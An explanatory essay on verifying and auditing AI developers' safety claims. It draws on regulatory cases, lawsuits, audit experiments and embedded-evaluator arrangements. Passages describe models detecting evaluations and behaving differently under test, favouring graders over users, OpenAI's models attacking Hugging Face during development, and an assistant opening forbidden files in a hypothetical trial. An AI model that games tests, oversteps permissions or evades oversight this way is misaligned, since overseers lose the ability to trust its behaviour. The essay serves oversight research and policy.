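| Company and product | What it claimed | What the authority alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Workado, a detector of AI-written text | 98% accuracy | 53% on general text |
| IntelliVision, facial recognition | Trained on millions of faces | Images of about 100,000 people |
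| Pieces Technologies, summaries of hospital records | Fewer than 1 "severe hallucination" in 100,000 | "Likely inaccurate", with no figure |

The FTC announced its case against Workado in April 2025. Workado had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate and promoted it for general use, but the model behind it had been trained mainly on academic writing, and the detector was 53% accurate in testing. If half the texts in a test are human-written, a coin flip will be right 50% of the time, so 53% is close to worthless. A teacher who trusted the 98% figure could have accused many honest students.

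The FTC's December 2024 case against IntelliVision involved something closer to a safety claim. The company said that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias, and the FTC alleged that it lacked the evidence to say so. IntelliVision also said that it had trained the software on millions of faces, when it had started with images of about 100,000 people and used software to create variations of them. That claim was misleading in a way that ISO 14021 covers.

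Texas settled with Pieces in September 2024, and the company denied wrongdoing. Its claim would have been extremely hard to support. By the 3 ÷ n rule for perfect test results, someone would need to check 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors, and doctors would have to agree on what "severe" means.

None of the three companies paid a fine. Under its general ban on deception, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence, only for breaking an order issued after it. The orders did change what the companies could say. Pieces agreed that if it advertised such a figure, it would either disclose how it defined and calculated the figure or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings.

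Rivals can also complain to the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body. Protzmann's *AI Washing and the Law* describes its objection to Microsoft's claims that an AI assistant made people more productive. Microsoft's evidence showed only that users felt more productive. These cases concern what AI products can do, and developers may be less willing to publicly dispute a rival's safety claims.

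### Safety marketing in court

Two states sued OpenAI over its safety claims in 2026. Florida filed first, on 1 June, under its law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. It also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026). The state argues that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including to parents of teenagers, while knowing that it was dangerous. It alleges that the chatbot has encouraged suicide and helped mass shooters.

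A court could find some of the quoted marketing false more easily than the rest. OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" is so general that no experiment could refute it. American courts often treat such vague boasts as "puffery", talk that no reasonable buyer would rely on. An assurance to parents about how a product treats teenagers is more specific, so the state can compare it with what the product did.

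American law generally treats vague praise as puffery, which sellers can't be sued over, so a developer that publishes a failure rate in the United States takes a greater legal risk than one that calls its model "responsible". The new European rules on green claims instead give sellers a reason to be specific.

Some of the complaint's evidence is also weak. Florida cites an international study to show that ChatGPT is unreliable. In that study, about 45% of answers to questions about the news contained errors. That figure covers several companies' chatbots, so it doesn't measure ChatGPT's error rate, and an error about the news is not evidence of danger to a child.

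California sued OpenAI in mid-November. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the safety claims at issue as allegedly deceptive. The allegations in both suits are unproven, but the suits show that states will use general law against a developer's safety marketing.

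### Whether the fines are large enough

A $1 million fine is small for any company subject to penalties under SB 53. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million in under half an hour. The table compares the maximum penalties for a developer just large enough to qualify and one with $20 billion in revenue.

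| Rule | Maximum | Share of $500 million | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, per violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| SB 53 before amendment | $10 million | 2% | 0.05% |
| RAISE Act before amendment, repeat violation | $30 million | 6% | 0.15% |
| Canada's greenwashing rules, if nobody can calculate the benefit | 3% of revenue | 3% | 3% |

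The fine is even smaller relative to the company's value, which Florida puts at more than $850 billion. A misleading safety claim that raised this value by a thousandth of 1% would be worth $8.5 million to shareholders.

Fines could add up, because SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations. California courts have sometimes counted many separate violations under older consumer laws. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. A court might treat a launch post with a million readers as one violation of SB 53 or as many, so a developer can't be sure of the smaller fine.

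A company that is sued also has to hand over documents, its executives may have to testify, and its customers read about the case. For a developer that sells to banks and governments, these consequences are probably a stronger deterrent than the $1 million fine.

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face, it argued that the law should go further. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who thought that stricter rules might help OpenAI by hindering competitors, and reassure regulators and investors. Support from the largest companies is therefore weak evidence that a law would restrain them.

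### How a regulator would find out

The size of a penalty matters little if nobody detects the offence. In the Workado case, anyone could paste text into the detector and count the mistakes. The Midas Project needed only to compare two public documents. Neither method works for a process claim such as "we tested this model for multiple weeks".

The law's main advantage over ISO 14021 here is that a state can compel a company to provide information by issuing a subpoena. A company can refuse a challenger's request for evidence, but a subpoena is legally binding. California served one on OpenAI at the end of September 2026, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball links the subpoena to the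 attack on Hugging Face and mentions reports that the FTC was also stepping up a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

But the state looked closely only after something had gone visibly wrong. Investigators have little reason to examine a developer's false claim if it has not yet led to an incident. For the rarest and worst dangers, the first clear evidence that a claim was false might be the catastrophe the developer had ruled out.

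Staff can warn the authorities sooner. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the Attorney General, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. According to the California State Assembly, amendments removed contractors from SB 53's protections. This is a serious omission because the outside experts a developer hires to attack its model may know better than anyone whether the launch post is accurate.

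### When companies say less

Liability can also suppress true statements, as it may have done in Canada. SB 53 limits this by combining its ban on misleading statements with a duty to disclose. A large developer has to summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and a missing summary is a violation, so it can't publish nothing to avoid the risk of a misleading statement.

Developers make useful statements that the duty doesn't cover, such as research on their models' faults and executives' interviews about dangers that nobody can yet measure. The good-faith exemption should protect most of these, but a cautious lawyer may still advise silence because proving good faith in court is expensive. The public would then lose some of the least polished and most informative statements.

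OpenAI's candour has already been used against it. Its admission that it couldn't definitively measure autonomy strengthened the Midas Project's case, and California investigated an attack that OpenAI had disclosed. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack, since most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. If companies are more likely to be sued when they're frank, developers will learn to volunteer less. Regulators could reduce this effect by imposing smaller penalties on companies that disclose promptly, which SB 53 permits but doesn't require.

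Making promises enforceable creates a similar incentive to promise less. A developer can obey SB 53 by following an undemanding framework, and Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a very low floor for this reason. In Zhu's comparison of frameworks, the share of changes that weakened a commitment fell slightly after SB 53 took effect, so there is no sign of a sudden retreat. Developers were already weakening their promises before they could be fined for breaking them. California now requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change.

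## What independent verification has to add

California can subpoena a developer's records, but its lawyers seldom have a reason to look until something has gone wrong. An auditor can look sooner. In the earlier example of a market with 100 products, 50 were safe, but 40 of the unsafe ones carried a safety claim too, so the claim gave a buyer only 56% confidence. Suppose every claim must now pass an audit that stops 90% of the false ones. Of the 40 unsafe products that carried the claim, 4 still do, and the chance that a product with the claim is safe becomes:

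50 ÷ (50 + 4) ≈ 93%

The audit also makes spending on safety more profitable than skipping it. Without the audit, buyers paid about $56 for any product with the claim, so a seller that spent $20 on safety kept $36 and one that spent nothing kept $56. With it, buyers would pay about $93. The safe seller would keep $73, while the unsafe one would have a one-in-ten chance of getting $93, or about $9 on average.

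The 90% is an invented figure, and a weaker audit does much less.

| False claims that the audit stops | Chance that a surviving claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 90% | 93% |
| 99% | 99% |

Rejecting true claims matters less to buyers than passing false ones. If the 90% audit also rejected a tenth of the true claims, confidence in the rest would fall only to 92%, but five honest sellers would unfairly lose their claims.

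### What an audit needs

The failures of green claims and AI safety claims suggest what an audit would need in order to stop most false claims.

| An audit needs | The failure behind the requirement |
|---|---|
| Access to confidential evidence | Outsiders can't confirm that OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" testing Sol |
| An agreed test method | Developers choose their own tests and baselines |
| Independence | An outside tester working under a company's control is doing a first-party check |
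| Freedom to publish | OpenAI mentioned external testing of Astra's safeguards in its launch post without naming the testers |
| A scope that matches the public claim | A certificate for management procedures can pass for a certificate for the model |
| Repetition after updates | Developers replace models and rewrite promises while old claims stay in circulation |
| A consequence for failure | ISO can't make a company withdraw a claim |

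ISO 14021 bans claims that depend on confidential evidence, but an auditor could check them. Hiring an outsider doesn't automatically meet any of these requirements, however. Energy Star officials, for instance, once approved an air cleaner without checking with the laboratory that had supposedly certified it. Audits of factories, carbon credits and diesel cars have failed in more instructive ways.

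### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, factories with a high potential for pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, no firm could audit a factory more than three years in a row, and a factory that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that, according to auditors and factories, an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than a proper audit cost, so some auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

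Together with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories. They randomly chose half of them for a new system with four parts:

- Each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool. It was a flat rate, high enough to pay for the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a repeat was 20%, but the visits were unannounced.
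- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the agency's.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they probably attracted less attention than very low readings would have. Under the new system, false reports were 23 percentage points less common, a drop of about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that better incentives, rather than better auditors, explain the change.

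The factories' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread in readings), mostly at the dirtiest sites. They faced the greatest risk from honest reporting because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, and they warn that the results may not carry over to other industries. The rechecks in particular are hard to apply to AI. An agency can measure the same chimney twice with standard equipment, but two teams testing a model for deception may disagree because they define deception differently. The finding about who pays seems easier to apply. Gujarat's auditors were separate firms that the law required factories to hire, yet more than a quarter of their audits contained a false pass.

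### Honest audits of inflated claims

Carbon credits have had the same conflict of interest. A credit represents one tonne of greenhouse gas that a project has removed or kept out of the air, and companies buy credits to offset their emissions. Outside verifiers check the projects, but the project's owner typically chooses and pays them, as Duflo and colleagues point out. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of projects that had produced about a fifth of all credits issued, and estimated that less than 16% of those credits represented real reductions.

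Paying the verifiers differently would probably not have fixed this, because many credits depend on a baseline that nobody can observe. Suppose a forest owner predicts that loggers would clear 1,000 hectares without a conservation project. With the project in place, they clear 100, and the owner claims to have saved 900. If they would have cleared only 200 without the project, it saved 100 hectares and the claim is nine times the true figure. An honest verifier can check the cleared area against satellite pictures and check that the owner used an approved method to make the prediction, but neither check would show that the prediction was wrong.

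AI developers have the same difficulty when they claim to have prevented something. The claim "Our safeguards stop 95% of attempted misuse" requires an estimate of the attempts that nobody noticed. If the auditor only checks that the developer followed its own procedure, a bad procedure will produce a bad number that passes the audit. So someone other than the developer has to set the method, and auditors have to be free to criticise it.

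Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, want a permanent body to maintain AI audit standards, as similar bodies do in accounting. They distrust both methods written by the industry and fixed rules. In under a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and then the ability to work with images, so an audit standard for the first version would soon have been useless. A permanent board could revise its methods as models changed. Companies would also be tempted to lobby it, and Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that companies have captured regulators and standards in other industries.

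### Products that recognise the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed an agreed test in competent laboratories because their software detected when they were being tested. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. If these matched the official test, it turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

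Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy when they put portable equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Repeating the laboratory test more carefully would not have revealed it. Despite the road measurements, Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical problems, and it admitted to the software only when regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

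AI models can often recognise tests too. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Today's models are far more capable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected how they behaved. The same research programme found that as reinforcement learning continued, models could increasingly favour what a grader preferred over what the user had asked for.

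Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but an AI developer could produce similar behavior unintentionally. If training rewards good test results, a model can learn to behave well mainly when it detects a test. The developer would then publish a misleading score in good faith, and an auditor who reran the same test would get the same score.

Auditors therefore need the equivalent of the road measurements, such as records of how the model behaved in training and in everyday use. They also need tests that the developer has not seen. OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Manheim and colleagues mention this case and argue that such access can invalidate a test even if the developer never trains on the questions.

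A test of the finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument using the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during development. A test just before release could not have prevented the attack. The example is a good one, although Apollo Research would benefit if developers accepted the argument, because its business is evaluating models and it has been preparing to place its staff inside developers.

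### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each began letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would have "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do.

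METR had already shown what such access can reveal. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. The public wording was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

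In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An outsider compared a published claim with the evidence behind it and published a partial disagreement, which is close to what an audit of a safety claim should look like.

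Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it explained that the material could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions and to describe what was missing. Companies don't always redact this much. In the spring, METR had examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Details of how fast a company's research is going are probably more valuable to its rivals than the material in the spring report.

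The terms Anthropic announced in October are narrower. The company can't veto publication and can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but Anthropic decides what belongs in each category.

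*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment for the assessment. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects to METR's social ties instead. It quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to decline the job. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. The social ties may be hard to avoid while so few people know how to do this work. The lack of authority is the more serious problem, because METR would lose its access when a company had the most to hide.

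Anthropic does pay its other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly because pooled or government funding, which Anthropic says would be better, doesn't exist yet. Accenture is too big to depend on this one client, but it resembles the auditors in Gujarat's old system more than those in the new one. It is also a customer, with the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and ISO and IEC class a customer's check as second-party.

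### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI offers less access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in November. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information and delay publication.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, gives detailed terms for a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for the work. It approves the staff whom Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a considerable gap given where the attack on Hugging Face began. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the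 OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside OpenAI's management will see them.

Apollo Research has six people and four months to find out whether OpenAI's models secretly work against their developers' intentions. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. An unusual condition allows Apollo to publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The condition protects OpenAI from an employee's careless remark, but it also gives the company some control over what Apollo can publish from its most informative witnesses.

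Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the four agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge that OpenAI would match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable. By early December Apollo was complaining too. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo's head of research, OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

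Measured against the requirements, the arrangements do best on access and worst on method and consequences.

| Requirement | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential evidence | Similar to an employee's access | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Agreed test method | None | None |
| Independence | No fee, but Anthropic could end the access | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI approves its staff |
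| Freedom to publish | No veto; Anthropic decides what fits the redaction categories | OpenAI can request redactions and delays |
| Scope that matches a public claim | Yes, for part of one risk report | Partly, for claims about alignment |
| Repetition | Anthropic has promised continuing access | Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027 |
| Consequence for failure | Bad publicity | Bad publicity and a report to a board committee |

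Evaluators can at least disclose the conditions they work under. Transluce will document these using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and Apollo insisted on the right to explain what it couldn't examine. A reader who knows that an evaluator saw only one part of one model's training won't mistake the result for approval of the whole model.

### Compulsory audits and levels of assurance

These arrangements are voluntary, and Illinois will be the first state to go further. Its law, SB 315, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This removes one weakness of the current arrangements, because a developer can't cancel a required audit it expects to fail.

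But the law also required Gujarat's factories to submit an audit every year, so the effect in Illinois will depend heavily on who picks the auditors, who pays them and whether anyone repeats their work. AI models can also change much faster than once a year. OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026 and was already holding back a successor that month. An annual audit can confirm that a developer follows its procedures, but a claim about a particular model needs a new check whenever the developer changes the model substantially.

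Readers will also need to know how thorough each audit was, because "independently audited" can become as vague as "eco-friendly". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). At the lowest level, auditors spend limited time on particular systems and rely on much of what the company tells them. At the highest, they verify continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The institute recommends the lowest level as a minimum for all developers of the most advanced AI, and the next level as an early goal for the leading companies.

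METR probably sees more at Anthropic than the lowest level requires, but it falls far short of the highest because it works on Anthropic's equipment and depends on Anthropic's records. The Volkswagen case illustrates the difference between levels, since an auditor who trusted the company's account of its software could have approved the cars, and only one who planned for deception would have tested them on the road.

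### The case against compulsory audits

Cost is the most familiar objection to independent verification, but it is the weakest one for the largest developers. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for a little over eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. A company that expects to invest $1 billion in evaluation can afford that many times over. A small developer might not be able to, which is a reason to limit the duty to large ones, as Illinois has done. Qualified people are scarcer than money, and if a law required many audits before there were enough auditors, developers would end up buying the kind of cheap report that factories bought in Gujarat.

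The security objection is harder to dismiss. Every additional evaluator with a company laptop could leak a secret or be tricked by a hacker. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a single breach at METR could expose two rivals. Having evaluators work on site and on the developer's own equipment reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Evaluators can also improve security. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic could then fix.

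Others object that nobody yet knows how to do these audits well. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has complained that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. She also warns that an evaluator who tests only a model may miss the effect of the software around it, which can make a weak model outperform a strong one. If a law required today's tests, developers would train their models to pass them, and the law would still require the tests long after they had stopped measuring anything useful.

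This argument is strong against certifying models as "safe" but much weaker against checking facts. An auditor doesn't need a theory of alignment to find out whether a test took place, whether the score in the launch post matches the records, or whether the developer ran five tests and reported the best three. Financial auditors do similar work without promising that a company will prosper. The first compulsory audits could be limited to such questions and still cover many of the claims that outsiders currently can't check.

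Critics rightly worry most about false assurance. Suppose buyers in the earlier example believe that the audit stops 90% of false claims when it really stops 10%. They will be 93% confident in claims that warrant only 58% confidence, and will pay $93 for products worth $58 on average. Without any audit, they would have paid $56 for products worth $56. The bad audit costs them money and rewards the unsafe sellers it fails to catch. Gyges similarly argues that presenting METR as a meaningful check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to evade real oversight.

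But voluntary audits carry this risk too, and they let a developer choose the evaluator and scope that suit it. A compulsory system can include random rechecks, as in Gujarat, to find out how many false claims the auditors miss. If a legislature won't pay for rechecks, it may do better to require disclosure and leave the word "audited" out of the law.

### One claim rewritten in three steps

Suppose a developer wants to announce that its new assistant "acts responsibly". ISO 14021 forbids environmental claims this vague, and no auditor could check the developer's claim, because it doesn't specify anything the assistant does.

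The developer can begin by making the claim specific: "When the assistant could finish a task only by opening files it had no permission to use, it opened them in 2% of trials, compared with 10% for our previous model." Readers then know which behaviour the developer measured and what it compared the result with.

The developer then supports the claim: "We ran 1,000 trials of each model, with the same settings that customers get. The assistant opened forbidden files in 20 trials and the previous model in 100. We have published the tasks, the scoring rules and the records of every trial." With 1,000 trials, the assistant's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3%, but not 10%. Anyone with access to both models can repeat the test, but they still can't rule out that the developer ran other tests and didn't report them, or that the assistant recognised the published tasks from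 its training.

An audit would deal with much of that. The claim could then read: "A public body chose and paid the auditor, who saw the records of all our tests for this behaviour. On 1 December the auditor tested the version now on sale on 200 tasks we had not seen. The model opened forbidden files in 6 of them, or 3%. The auditor did not test for other kinds of misbehaviour. We will withdraw this claim if we change the model and the new version has not passed an audit."

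The auditor's 3% is slightly worse than the developer's 2%, though with only 200 tasks the difference could easily be luck. The developer should still advertise the 3%, because someone else has checked it. The full statement is too long for a slogan, so a launch post could give the rate and the auditor's name in one line and put the rest directly below. The developer would still have no grounds for using the word "responsibly".
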